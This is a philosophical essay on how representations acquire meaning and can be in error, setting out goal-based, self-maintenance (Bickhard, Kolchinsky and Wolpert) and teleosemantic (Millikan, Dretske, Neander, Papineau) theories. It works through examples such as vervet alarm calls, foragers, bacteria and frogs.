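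Müller asks, "'Success' to whom?" He answers that the experimenters defined success from outside and that the programmers' settings produced it. This is only half right. Although the programmers chose neither the words nor the categories, they wrote the rule that strengthens a word after a match. If they had reversed it to strengthen words after a mismatch, the agents would have kept using words that misled their hearers, and nothing in the agents would have detected a problem.

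A defender of Steels could reply that evolution set the rewards of animals too, and that an animal with its rewards reversed would also pursue the wrong things. That is true, but the animal would starve, whereas the simulated agents lose only a tenth of a point on the strength of a word when a guessing game fails.

Müller adds that the robots only model linguistic communication, and that a model of lactation produces no milk. This comparison carries less weight, because it assumes that meaning, like milk, cannot be produced by a model. Some models do produce what they model, as when a computer model of an adding machine adds. *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the simulations, objects to the task itself on the grounds that language is not merely naming. It argues that language evolved because it let people acquire new categories through instruction, not so that agents looking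 at the same objects could tell each other which one they had in mind.

### The paradox of intentions

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, discusses computationalism, the view that the mind is a digital computer. The symbols such a mind computes with either already mean something to it or don't. If they do, it needed meaningful symbols before it could think, so it cannot have acquired them by thinking. If they don't, it starts without attention, interest, desire or any other state directed at something. Müller argues that a system cannot acquire meanings without such states, so this one never will. A mind that is a computer must therefore have some meanings from birth. He calls the problem a paradox of intentions, because the system would need intentions to ground its symbols and grounded symbols to have intentions.

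The argument depends on the claim that acquiring a meaning requires desire. Müller supports it with a problem for causal theories of reference, which Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s. People's uses of the word "gold" are causally linked to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undetected fake gold. None of these links stands out by itself as the one that determines the meaning. Müller, following Putnam's later criticism of his own theory, holds that the speakers' desire to refer to that particular metal is also needed to determine the meaning.

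Müller thinks Searle granted the computer too much. The man in the Chinese Room understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it, but a computer does none of these things. In his view, it only acts in accordance with rules rather than following them, like a vending machine that takes coins and releases a can. He concludes that whatever lets people and animals acquire meanings is not computational, and suggests desire as "a good candidate".

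But a desire to refer to gold is already about gold, so it cannot explain how anything first came to be about gold. It is also much richer than the goals Müller later ascribed to plants, which do not want to refer to anything. His 2025 overview, *Philosophy of AI*, uses "goal" in a still more demanding sense. It leaves open whether a nonliving system can have "real goals" of the sort that choice and responsibility require, such as goals that have subjective value for the system and that it recognises as important after reflection. Protozoa have no such goals. Even if machines cannot have them either, they might still have goals of the modest kind that the 2015 argument requires.

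### From norms to goals

The weakest step in Müller's 2015 argument is from norms to goals. He is right that nobody can try without a goal, or fail in an attempt without making one. But a representation can be wrong when nobody was attempting anything. Joan, who took a small fox for a cat, need not have been trying to classify animals. The fox ran past and she formed a false belief. Müller could answer that Joan has goals and that her eyesight serves them. That is plausible, but he would still have to explain how these background goals make this particular belief false.

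Goals also seem to supply the wrong standard for judging whether a signal is true. Suppose one of the robots in the predator scenario reacts to a shadow and gives a false alarm. Its neighbour hides, and by luck a real predator that neither robot had detected goes past without finding it. A true alarm could also send the neighbour into a hole where another predator is waiting. If the robots have the goal of surviving, the first outcome is a success and the second a failure, even though the first alarm was false and the second true. True signals usually help, which may be why truth and success are easy to confuse.

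To justify the step, a defender of Müller would have to show how a goal determines what a symbol has to match, and not only what has to happen for the system to do well. The defender would also have to deal with norms that do not seem to come from goals. A heart that stops pumping has failed, although it was not trying to do anything. Perhaps it fails only relative to the animal's goals, but that needs an argument, and so does the parallel claim about the customs of a linguistic community. Finally, a system would have to be able to have these goals before it has any content. Müller evidently thinks protozoa have such goals, but he does not explain why a protozoan's movements count as pursuing a goal if FOTOC's do not.

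## Norms from self-maintenance: living systems and their errors

A protozoan soon dies if it stops feeding, whereas FOTOC is not alive, and this difference might explain why the protozoan has goals and FOTOC does not. Müller attributes a version of this idea to Ezequiel Di Paolo, who holds that artificial systems of this kind have no desires because they have no *precarious* life, meaning one that would end if the organism stopped acting to sustain it. If so, things can go right or wrong for a robot only if it has something to lose.

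Mark Bickhard built interactivism, a theory of meaning, on a similar idea. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008) begins with the physics of things that last and derives first functions and then representation from it.

### From a flame to a bacterium

Some things, such as atoms, last until something disturbs them with enough energy, even if they are sealed off from everything else. Other things last only while energy or material flows through them. They are *far from thermodynamic equilibrium*, the settled state that an isolated system ends up in. Sometimes the supply comes entirely from outside, as when pumps keep chemicals moving through a laboratory vat.

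A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, melts the wax so that it can climb the wick, and vaporises it there. The hot gases rise, which removes waste and draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls such a process *self-maintenant*. But a flame can only burn, so it can't switch to another activity when the wax runs low.

In an example that Bickhard takes from Donald Campbell, a bacterium swims straight on while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles at random when it is heading towards less. Swimming helps it survive only in the first situation. By switching between the two activities, the bacterium keeps up its ability to maintain itself as conditions change, which makes it *recursively self-maintenant*. A thermostat also switches between two activities, but turning on the furnace does nothing to keep the thermostat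 in existence.

For Bickhard, a process *serves a function* insofar as it helps a far-from-equilibrium system persist. This covers a heart that pumps, but it doesn't explain why a failing heart is still *supposed* to pump. His explanation is that the other organs' work presupposes that the heart will pump, because blood cannot deliver oxygen unless something in the heart's position pumps it. The heart's function therefore depends on how the body works now, not on its evolutionary history.

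When a candle flame melts wax, the melting serves a function, and Bickhard counts functions as normative, but the flame has no goals. He therefore has to reject a premise of the argument for goals, that there are norms only where there are goals. His conclusion is still close to Müller's, because he finds representation only in systems that can vary what they do to keep themselves going, and those systems have at least a modest kind of goal.

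### Anticipations that can fail

Swimming helps the bacterium only under certain conditions, for instance if there is more sugar ahead. When it starts to swim, its activity presupposes those conditions in the same sense that circulation presupposes a working heart. This doesn't require the bacterium to think. Because the conditions may not hold, the presupposition can be true or false, and Bickhard proposes that this is the simplest form of representation. Its content is roughly that swimming will work here.

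He distinguishes representation from detection. Contact with its surroundings might leave an animal in internal state A or B. Ending up in A separates one kind of place from another, but A does not yet represent anything. If the animal has also learned or inherited a link from A to a further possibility, such as flicking out its tongue and eating, then it is prepared for something that may not happen, and this preparation has content. By that standard, FOTOC's states only detect, because they register that the robot is turning but do not prepare it for anything.

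More complex animals have to choose among possible interactions, so they need indications of several at once. A frog, for example, may have one fly to its left, another to its right and a worm in front. Such indications can also form chains, as when opening the refrigerator makes it possible to get a drink. Borrowing from the psychologist Jean Piaget, Bickhard describes a child's grasp of a toy block as a web of these possibilities. The child can turn the block to see its back, chew it or drop it, and each option leads to the others. The web survives when the child puts the block in a toy box but not when someone burns it.

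Numbers are harder to account for, because a system can't physically act on the number three. Bickhard imagines a mechanism that tries an action three times before giving up, and a second mechanism that interacts with the first and can pick out this feature of it. This is only a sketch, and it leaves open what would make the second mechanism's state about the number three rather than about trying or giving up.

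### Errors that the system can detect

Bickhard requires a theory of representation to explain how a system could, at least occasionally, detect errors in its own representations. He calls this *system-detectable error*. A fuel gauge cannot detect its own errors, although a driver can discover that it is wrong. Animals correct their behaviour and learn from mistakes, and a mistake can guide learning only if it makes a difference inside the animal.

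The requirement is hard to meet because of an old sceptical argument. To check a representation against the world, one would need access to the world that did not go through representations, and nobody has that. Bickhard thinks the main rival theories all run into this problem. On Dretske's theory, an internal state comes to control a movement because it indicates the condition on which the movement's success depends. Bickhard objects that the animal has the state but no access to its correlation with the condition, so only an observer who can see both the animal and its surroundings could tell that the state was wrong.

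Bickhard makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of error. When someone mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night, Fodor counts this as an error because horses would not trigger the thought "cow" unless cows did, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard objects that this makes the content depend on many hypothetical situations that the thinker has no access to. He also offers a counterexample, in which a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter can bind to a nerve cell only because the cell has a receptor for the real one. The poison's binding depends on the neurotransmitter's and not the reverse, but the cell has not made a false judgement.

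In interactivism, the frog anticipates how its internal states will develop after it flicks its tongue. If they develop differently, the mismatch is between the anticipated and actual internal states. This avoids the sceptical problem because the frog does not have to compare an inner picture with the fly itself.

This advantage has limits. When an anticipation fails, the frog can detect that something went wrong, but not whether the target was a pellet or its tongue missed. Some errors also produce no mismatch. A bacterium might swim towards a useless chemical that its receptors cannot distinguish from sugar. The concentration keeps rising as it should, so nothing inside the bacterium registers a failure even as it starves. Bickhard can still call the presupposition false, because swimming is not helping the bacterium survive. But only a biologist who knows about both the bacterium and the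 chemical can identify this error, and Bickhard raised the same objection to Dretske's account.

Dretske can also reply that the correlation between an internal state and a condition affects an animal through learning, even though the animal never inspects it. A movement succeeds more often if the state that triggers it correlates with the right condition, and success strengthens the link between the state and the movement. So Bickhard has shown why error should matter to the system, but not that every rival theory leaves error for an observer to identify.

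### Scrambling what a forager knows

Interactivism gives no way to measure how much of what a system registers is meaningful to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) provide one in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define *syntactic information* as any statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings, and *semantic information* as the part of syntactic information that the system needs to keep existing.

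To find that part, they scramble some of the correlations, let events run on and see whether the system's *viability*, or how well it does, falls. A rock moved from one field to another is as intact a year later as it would have been if left in place. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is much the same after an hour. But a bird that has hidden food around a forest will probably die if someone moves it to a random place, because its memories no longer match its surroundings.

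In a small example of the calculation, food is equally likely to be to the left or right of a forager, and a nearby pebble is equally likely to be white or grey, independently of where the food is. The forager's memory correctly records the food's location and the pebble's colour. The forager has time to walk to only one side, and it survives if it finds the food.

The mutual information between the memory X and the surroundings Y is

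I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

There are four possible situations, each with probability 1/4, and each goes with its own memory state, which therefore also has probability 1/4. Every term in the sum is 1/4 × log₂ [(1/4) / (1/16)] = 1/4 × 2, so the total is 2 bits. Taking the probability of survival as the viability, the main ways of scrambling the memory give these results:

| What is scrambled | Information left | Probability of survival |
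|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 1 |
| Pebble's colour | 1 bit | 1 |
| Food's location | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 bits | 1/2 |

The semantic information is the smallest amount that leaves viability where it was:

S = min I(X; Y), over all scramblings that leave viability unchanged

In this example, the semantic information is 1 bit, the one about the food. The bit about the pebble is just as accurate but doesn't affect survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of semantic to syntactic information the system's *semantic efficiency*, which is 1/2 here.

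In their own simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one holds food, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. The agent can eat at once if the food is in the middle or next to it, so it loses nothing by confusing those three locations, and only about 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic.

### How much accuracy a forager needs

*Exo-Daisy World* (2024), an application to a model planet, notes that the full calculation is feasible only for the smallest systems. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) made it manageable by tracking only the forager's heading and the nearest item of food.

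Their simulated forager moves at a constant speed and burns fuel. It collects any food within a distance r and detects food within a distance R, four times r. On detecting an item, it turns towards it and keeps going until it collects something. The researchers added noise to the sensor, so the forager sets off in a random direction within some angle of the right one. Each halving of this range of directions gives the forager one more bit of information. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

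Moderate noise did almost no harm. With a good enough sensor, foragers lived about 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel would last. For a forager with no sense of direction at all, the researchers' formula gives about 0.83 of a full tank, including what it eats by chance after starting with half a tank. The decline begins at what they call the *semantic threshold*:

log₂ [π / arcsin(r/R)] ≈ 3.6 bits

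The threshold comes from simple geometry. A forager that sets out towards food at the edge of its range can be up to about 14.5 degrees off course and still pass close enough to collect it, so greater accuracy brings no benefit. The threshold stayed the same at different speeds and for foragers that searched in other ways, such as wandering at random. The same formula gives the accuracy a golfer needs when aiming a putt, leaving aside the ball's speed, so the result is about meaning only if the forager's survival makes it so.

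Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the measure to a bacterium much like Campbell's. It lives on a grid of 100 cells and can sense up to nine nutrients in its own cell and the neighbouring ones. It tumbles if the count is zero or has dropped, and otherwise keeps going. It loses a twentieth of its maximum weight with each step, regains a fifth with each nutrient, and dies when nothing is left. When the researchers limited how high it could count, survival barely fell with a limit between four and eight, but fell sharply at three or below. How high it needed to count also depended on its surroundings. If a 10% loss of survival was acceptable, counting to three was enough where food was scarcest, but richer surroundings required counting to four, because a lower limit hid the differences between one place and the next.

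These are simulations, and *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes proposals to study semantic information in synthetic cells. The simulations show that one can separate the information an organism uses to stay alive from the rest. Whether the information it uses should be called *meaning* depends on whether that information can be false.

### Useful falsehoods and harmful truths

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information lowers its viability. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away from it. But this bacterium senses the direction correctly and only its response is wrong. The opposite problem arises when a false alarm happens to save a robot from a predator it had not detected. The alarm was useful, so by this standard it was not a misrepresentation.

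The measure also has trouble with ordinary mistakes, where the disjunction problem returns in probabilistic form. Suppose the forager's memory is unreliable, and when it is in the state that usually goes with food on the left, the food is there nine times out of ten. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content of a state as the probabilities of the different surroundings given that state, once the useless correlations are removed. The content here is therefore "left with probability 0.9, right with probability 0.1". Because this content already includes the possibility of food on the right, the state does not count as mistaken when the food is there.

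Bickhard does better here, at least for complex animals. A rabbit might bolt into its burrow when a cloud's shadow passes over. If its state indicates only that running will lead to safety, the indication is true, because the rabbit does reach safety. The rabbit counts as mistaken only if it represented a hawk. Bickhard can say that it did if the same state also led it to anticipate other things, such as seeing a hawk if it looked up. The representation would then be useful, because running led to safety, but false, because the rabbit would not have seen a hawk.

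Some creatures, such as bacteria, have only one or two anticipations. When a bacterium swims toward sugar, it is hard to tell whether it anticipates that there is sugar ahead or that swimming will help, because nothing else it does depends on the difference.

### Does a bacterium represent anything?

Bickhard thinks a bacterium that starts to swim already represents its surroundings in a minimal way. Müller would presumably disagree, since he holds that plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics.

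They agree that things can go well or badly for a bacterium but disagree about how much more is needed for representation. Müller does not say exactly what is missing, but he distinguishes an "easy" problem, explaining and reproducing what meaning enables a system to do, from a "hard" one, explaining how physics gives rise to meaning at all. He considers the experience of understanding to be an elementary part of understanding. If semantics requires experience, few people would say a bacterium has semantics, and neither goals nor norms would settle whether any other system has it.

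A better reason for doubt, which does not depend on experience, comes from the simulation by Brand and colleagues. Its rule for when the bacterium keeps going and when it tumbles fully accounts for how the simulated bacterium moves, so adding that the bacterium presupposes food ahead predicts nothing new. The rule does require a record of the previous count, which may be a better candidate for a representation, but by Bickhard's own distinction such a record only detects.

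The frog has to choose one of several opportunities, and it is hard to explain its choice without mentioning some internal indication of each. Bickhard himself notes that the frog selects among indicated possibilities, whereas conditions simply trigger the bacterium's activity. He could say that representation starts with cases like the frog rather than the bacterium and keep most of his theory, but he would lose the claim that representation arises as soon as a system adapts its self-maintenance to its surroundings.

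The simulations cannot decide the matter. They show that information from its sensors keeps the bacterium alive, which Müller has no reason to deny.

### Is persistence a norm or only a fact?

The whole approach assumes that it is in some sense *better* for a living thing to go on living. A flame keeps itself burning, but when it goes out, nothing has obviously gone wrong unless somebody wanted the light. Bickhard concedes in a note that stability is not itself normative, and says that functions are normative *relative to* it. But this looks like the conditional "ought" in von Wright's example of a hut that ought to be heated if it is to be habitable. The wax likewise has to melt if the flame is to go on burning, but nothing so far shows that the flame ought to go on burning.

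Bickhard expects resistance from followers of David Hume, who is usually read as having shown that no "ought" follows from an "is". On that reading, any new term in a conclusion must be defined using terms in the premises, so a conclusion drawn from facts can only restate facts. Bickhard replies that some definitions don't supply a phrase that can replace the defined term. For example, David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define points and lines only through their relations to one another, so no phrase can replace "point" wherever it occurs. If this is right, it removes one argument that norms cannot arise from facts, but it doesn't show that they arise in a flame.

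His stronger argument is that persistence is not an arbitrary standard. A flame exists only as long as something maintains it, whereas nothing has to keep it extinguished. This asymmetry is physical and does not depend on anyone's interests. It gives a good reason to judge a system's activities by what they contribute to its persistence rather than to its ending, a standard by which a draught that blows out a flame would serve a function. The asymmetry does not settle whether a system that falls short has *failed* or merely stopped.

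According to Moss (2024) in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, Immanuel Kant held that nobody can study an organism without treating its parts as existing for the sake of the whole. Kant thought this purposiveness comes from how people have to judge organisms and is not a discovery about nature. Moss asks whether today's theories of living agency have got beyond this position.

In their mathematical account of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise approaches in which a scientist assigns the system a goal, because the resulting information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Yet they acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function in their own framework. They defend this choice on the grounds that every physical system has some degree of existence, that almost any other goal requires staying in existence, and that viability may one day be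 derived from the system's own dynamics. The calculation works equally well when the goal is a doctor's. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the same mathematics to medical technology and defines semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence".

The measure also works for simulated foragers, whose "death" means that a variable has reached zero. Di Paolo's point about precarious life therefore adds something the measure lacks. A robot with a flat battery stays intact and can be recharged, whereas an organism that runs out of energy falls apart. This does not rule out precarious machines, but having to find a charging point is not enough to make a machine precarious.

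Even if persistence is a norm, it seems too narrow to explain all meaning. People know the dates of battles and the colours of pebbles, and most of this knowledge will never affect whether they survive. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) proposes a different measure of semantic information, partly because systems such as neural networks may have semantic properties without any built-in connection to survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, stay closer to Bickhard but define error as a lack of coordination among an animal's learned ways of acting and its goals, so a mistake need not threaten its life.

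Some animals also do things that shorten their lives. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. If we judge the salmon's instincts by whether they keep it alive, the ones that guide this journey are malfunctioning. Biologists would say that they are working properly, because only salmon that made the journey left descendants.

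## Norms from selection: functions without goals

Teleosemantics takes its standard of error from selection histories like the salmon's. An organ, an instinct or a signal has a selected function, and it can fail to perform it whether or not anyone wanted the effect. If such a failure is enough to make a representation wrong, the third premise of the argument for goals is false, because a standard can exist where nothing is pursuing a goal.

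### Half a bit of information

The theory's main attraction is its answer to the disjunction problem. A purely causal theory, on which a state means whatever causes it, counts Joan's mistaken thought about the fox as true. *Covariance II*, a chapter on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, adds that the match also fails in the other direction, since not every cat causes a thought of a cat. Saying that a state means whatever it *reliably* goes with doesn't repair the causal theory, because reliability doesn't identify errors either.

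Suppose a monkey on lookout meets eagles and snakes equally often and has two calls. Nine times out of ten it gives call A for an eagle and call B for a snake, and one time in ten it gives the other call. The information that the calls C carry about the dangers D is the listener's initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit, minus the uncertainty that remains after a call:

I(C; D) = 1 − [0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1)] ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

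This figure describes the whole pattern of calls and dangers, and it doesn't show that the other 10% are errors. A lookout in another troop could give call A for nine snakes in ten and call B for nine eagles in ten. Its calls would also carry 0.53 bits, but the pairings that look like mistakes in the first troop would be usual in the second.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so the dangers carry as much information about the calls as the calls do about the dangers. *Teleosemantics!*, an online forum post, uses this symmetry to argue that correlation can't explain why a map is about the territory and not the reverse. It argues that the map is about the territory because some process has optimised the map to fit the territory. This would extend the theory beyond natural selection, perhaps to the training of language models.

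We can now add a payoff for how monkeys respond to a call. Looking up earns 1 point if there is an eagle, looking down earns 1 point if there is a snake, and a mismatch earns nothing. In the first troop, a monkey that looks up on hearing A and down on hearing B earns 0.9 points on average. One that ignores the calls earns 0.5, and one that does the reverse earns 0.1. If points mean offspring, the first kind of monkey will spread. When a monkey calls A for a snake, listeners now look at the sky while the snake approaches, so those 10% of cases have become failures.

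The payoff ranks outcomes, and it also explains why the monkeys look up when they hear A. Looking up helped earlier monkeys when there was an eagle. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives a similar account of real vervet monkeys in Kenya, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm.

### Functions that depend on history

Most teleosemanticists define functions by their history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) is a standard defence of this approach. In Karen Neander's version, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and so caused selection to favour the genes behind it. A heart defective from birth still has the function of pumping blood because of what earlier hearts did. If its function were only what it can do now, it could not malfunction.

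Selection can give a trait a function that it rarely performs. Papineau points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilisation is still their function. A trait can also lose a function over time, as penguins' flippers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, they descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions.

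The selection need not be genetic either. Teleosemanticists also appeal to learning, in which rewards preserve some responses and eliminate others, and to the spread of cultural habits. These other kinds of selection matter because genes have not been selected for helping people remember particular facts, such as the date of a battle.

### Content from the users of a signal

Ruth Millikan derives a signal's content mainly from how its users respond to it. In her theory, every representation has a *producer* that makes it and a *consumer* that responds to it. These can be two animals or two parts of one brain. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes them as cooperative devices that have evolved together, so that each depends on the other to do its job.

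A signal's content is what signals of that kind had to correspond to on the past occasions when performing the consumer's function helped consumers of that kind to spread. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and beavers nearby dive. Diving saved earlier beavers when there was danger and wasted their energy when there wasn't. The splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time. It is false if there is no danger, whatever made the beaver slap its tail.

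The honeybee's dance shows how this can work for new messages. The direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the nectar's direction and distance. A dance can direct bees to a spot that no bee has ever visited, because selection favoured the whole system of correspondences rather than each dance separately. Papineau applies the same idea to the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before he wrote it down. The thought gets its function from the system that combines simpler concepts. Teleosemanticists still have to explain those simpler concepts, and the encyclopedia entry says that neither they nor their rivals have clearly explained how people think about democracy or quarks.

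Papineau has a similar theory for creatures with desires. The specific function of thirst is to get water into the body, and thirst has performed this function even if a diseased stomach then fails to absorb the water. A belief that guides the thirsty animal is true if acting on it will satisfy the thirst. This reverses Müller's order of explanation, in which meaning depends on goals. For Papineau, selection determines what a desire is for, and the desire then determines what beliefs mean. He therefore avoids the circularity that threatens anyone who thinks a system must represent a goal to have it.

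Critics object that some desires, like John's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia, could never have had such a function. Papineau can reply that this desire, like the thought about toothpicks, combines older parts.

### Content from what produces a signal

Fred Dretske's account starts with the producer of a representation. In his sense of "indicate", nothing can indicate a falsehood, but a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so. A representation's content is the condition it has the function of indicating, and the representation is false when it occurs without that condition.

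Dretske tested this on ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point to magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. Whether this is a natural mistake depends on the magnets' function. The magnets helped earlier bacteria find oxygen-free water by tracking the local magnetic field, and they are still tracking it. If their function is to indicate the field, the bacteria have made no error.

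The problem of distal content is to explain how a state can be about a distant thing and not about the nearer links in the causal chain. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober use "the hard problem" for the demand that a theory solve both this problem and the disjunction problem.

Dretske answered by appealing to learning. As Stich explains, when conditioning gives a state control of a movement because the state indicates some condition, indicating that condition becomes the state's function. Dretske argued that if the animal can always learn new ways of detecting the same thing, the state cannot represent any fixed list of nearer signs. But requiring learning seems to rule out error in senses that work from birth, and he later dropped it as a general requirement.

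Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning does not ensure that misrepresentation is possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but in a way that suggests how to build a better theory.

Neander also looks at the producer but replaces strict indication with causation. A sensory system has the function of going into certain states in response to certain things, and each state represents what is supposed to cause it. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a particular state in response to red, the state means that red is present. It is false when something that isn't red causes it, as can happen in a colour illusion.

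Neander uses an asymmetry to explain why a perceptual state represents an object rather than a nearer cause, such as the light reflected from it. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. She offers this only as a theory of perception. It could not explain thoughts about tomorrow, because future events do not cause present thoughts.

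### Shea's stabilised successes

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) doesn't require producers or consumers to be separate parts. This suits brains, where many areas send signals back and forth. Shea starts with the outcomes a system achieves. The system must achieve an outcome robustly, that is, in response to various inputs and in various conditions, and some process must have *stabilised* that outcome. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's past contribution to the organism's own survival. The last of these resembles Bickhard's self-maintenance.

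Finally, parts inside the system must stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit. This may be a correlation or a correspondence of structure, as in a rat's internal map of its surroundings. The content is whatever most directly explains how those parts produced the stabilised outcome. If a part correlates with the position of some food, and this correlation explains how the animal has reached food, the part represents the food's position. It misrepresents when the food is somewhere else.

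The robustness requirement excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that theories of this kind attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where talk of representation explains nothing. His objection is similar to the earlier doubt about whether a bacterium represents food when it swims forward.

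Teleosemanticists can accept that bacteria represent things, as Millikan's theory seems to imply, or they can tighten the theory. Peter Schulte, for example, suggests requiring a sensory system to have *constancy mechanisms*, like those that let people see a receding car as the same size while its image on the retina shrinks. A selected function would then be necessary for content but not sufficient, which is also Müller's view of goals.

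### Fodor's rival without functions

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem using only present causal relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published the first version of his theory of *asymmetric dependence* in 1987 and refined it in 1990. In Joan's case, as in that of the horse mistaken for a cow, the link between foxes and her state depends on the link between cats and that state, but not the reverse, so the state means "cat". The theory doesn't use history, functions or goals.

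The main objection is that the asymmetry seems to depend on the meaning it is supposed to explain. The connection between cats and Joan's state could break in several ways. If all cats became enormous and green, they would no longer cause the state, but a small fox at dusk still would, since it would still look the way cats used to look. Fodor needs to exclude this case and keep the one in which Joan stops using the state to think about cats. But a theory of content cannot rely on that description, because it has to explain what makes the state about cats in the first place.

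Fodor can reply that the laws connecting cats with the state either depend on each other in the right way or don't, however anyone identifies them. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the asymmetry. Teleosemanticists can at least explain why one of the causes is special, by saying that responding to it helped earlier animals or earned a reward.

### Alarms that are usually false

The two-call example makes truth and success look more closely linked than they are. Papineau imagines vervets that give the eagle alarm at the slightest hint of an eagle, so most of their alarms are false. He gives no figures, but a simple case shows why this could be the best policy.

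Suppose 100 dark shapes pass over the troop, of which five are eagles and 95 are clouds or aeroplanes. The troop loses 1 unit of time and energy with every alarm, and an average of 100 units when an eagle arrives without one. A lookout that waits for a clearer view can rule out most of the clouds, but the delay sometimes lets an eagle through.

| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Eagles missed | Total cost |
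|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call at every shape | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait for a clearer view | 4 | 5 | 1 | 109 |
| Never call | 0 | 0 | 5 | 500 |

The first policy is best, even though 95% of its alarms are false. In general, it pays to call whenever the probability p of an eagle satisfies

p × 100 > 1

so a lookout should call at any shape with more than a 1% chance of being an eagle. The more careful lookout gives far more accurate alarms, but its troop does worse.

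This shows that a signal's content need not be its usual cause, since clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these alarms. It is also a problem for Dretske's definition of indication, which requires a probability of 1. An alarm that coincides with an eagle one time in 20 has never indicated eagles, unless Dretske can specify background conditions that exclude the clouds. Papineau's account avoids this problem, since the false alarms bring no benefit and the alarm system survives because of what happens in the 5% of cases when there is an eagle.

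If the alarm meant only that there *might* be an eagle, it would be true every time. Papineau can reject this reading because the mere chance of an eagle never made looking up useful. The policy of calling at every shape succeeds overall, but each false alarm still detracts from that success.

A false representation can also lead to success by luck, as it did when a false alarm saved a robot from a predator. Papineau describes a similar case, in which a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets the water it wanted, but its belief hasn't performed its function, which was to guide the monkey to water in the stream. Papineau compares the belief to camouflage that saves an insect without hiding it, by delighting a child whose laughter scares off a bird.

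Selection is a better basis for norms here than the goal of survival alone because it separates how earlier successes came about from whether the present case ends well.

The hardest cases are beliefs that are useful *because* they are false. Papineau supposes, without vouching for the biology, that most people overrate their social standing and that this keeps them enterprising. He gives the belief two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling. One function is to boost morale. The other is to guide action, which requires the belief to be true. For example, people who enter a popularity contest for the $100 prize because they think they are popular are likely to lose if they are wrong. This solution needs an independent reason why guiding action is the function that determines content. Papineau's reason is that people ascribe content to explain how actions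 succeed. Someone who believes that there are lobsters in a bay puts traps there, and the truth of the belief explains the catch.

### What a frog snaps at

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet thrown past it. Fodor used the frog to argue that functions leave content undetermined. If the small dark things in a frog's pond are always flies, a history of snapping at flies is equally a history of snapping at small dark things. A frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong on the first description but right on the second.

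Even where the two differ, selection favours a whole chain of effects. In the encyclopedia entry's example, antelopes with altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, so they could live higher up, eat better grass, resist disease and leave more young. All these effects contributed to the selection of the altered haemoglobin. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, which let the frog catch prey and feed itself.

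Versions of teleosemantics differ over which part of the causal chain a state represents. For Millikan, the frog's state means that there is frog food, because only food explains how snapping helped earlier frogs, so the frog misrepresents the pellet. For Neander, the state means that there is something small, dark and moving. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. On her view, the frog represents the pellet correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand misrepresents the hand.

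Papineau argues that the signal's content is "flying insect". If an insect is caught but never reaches the bloodstream, the fault may lie with swallowing or digestion, so catching the insect is the only effect specific to the system that the signal guides. He had earlier thought that the content was indeterminate.

Neander objects that on Millikan's theory, the frog's state should have an absurdly specific meaning, such as food that is free of infection with no crow standing nearby, since an infected fly or a crow could cancel the benefit. Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of these extra conditions, and it isn't. This reply uses the sensitivity of the producer, the visual system, to limit the consumer's contribution to content.

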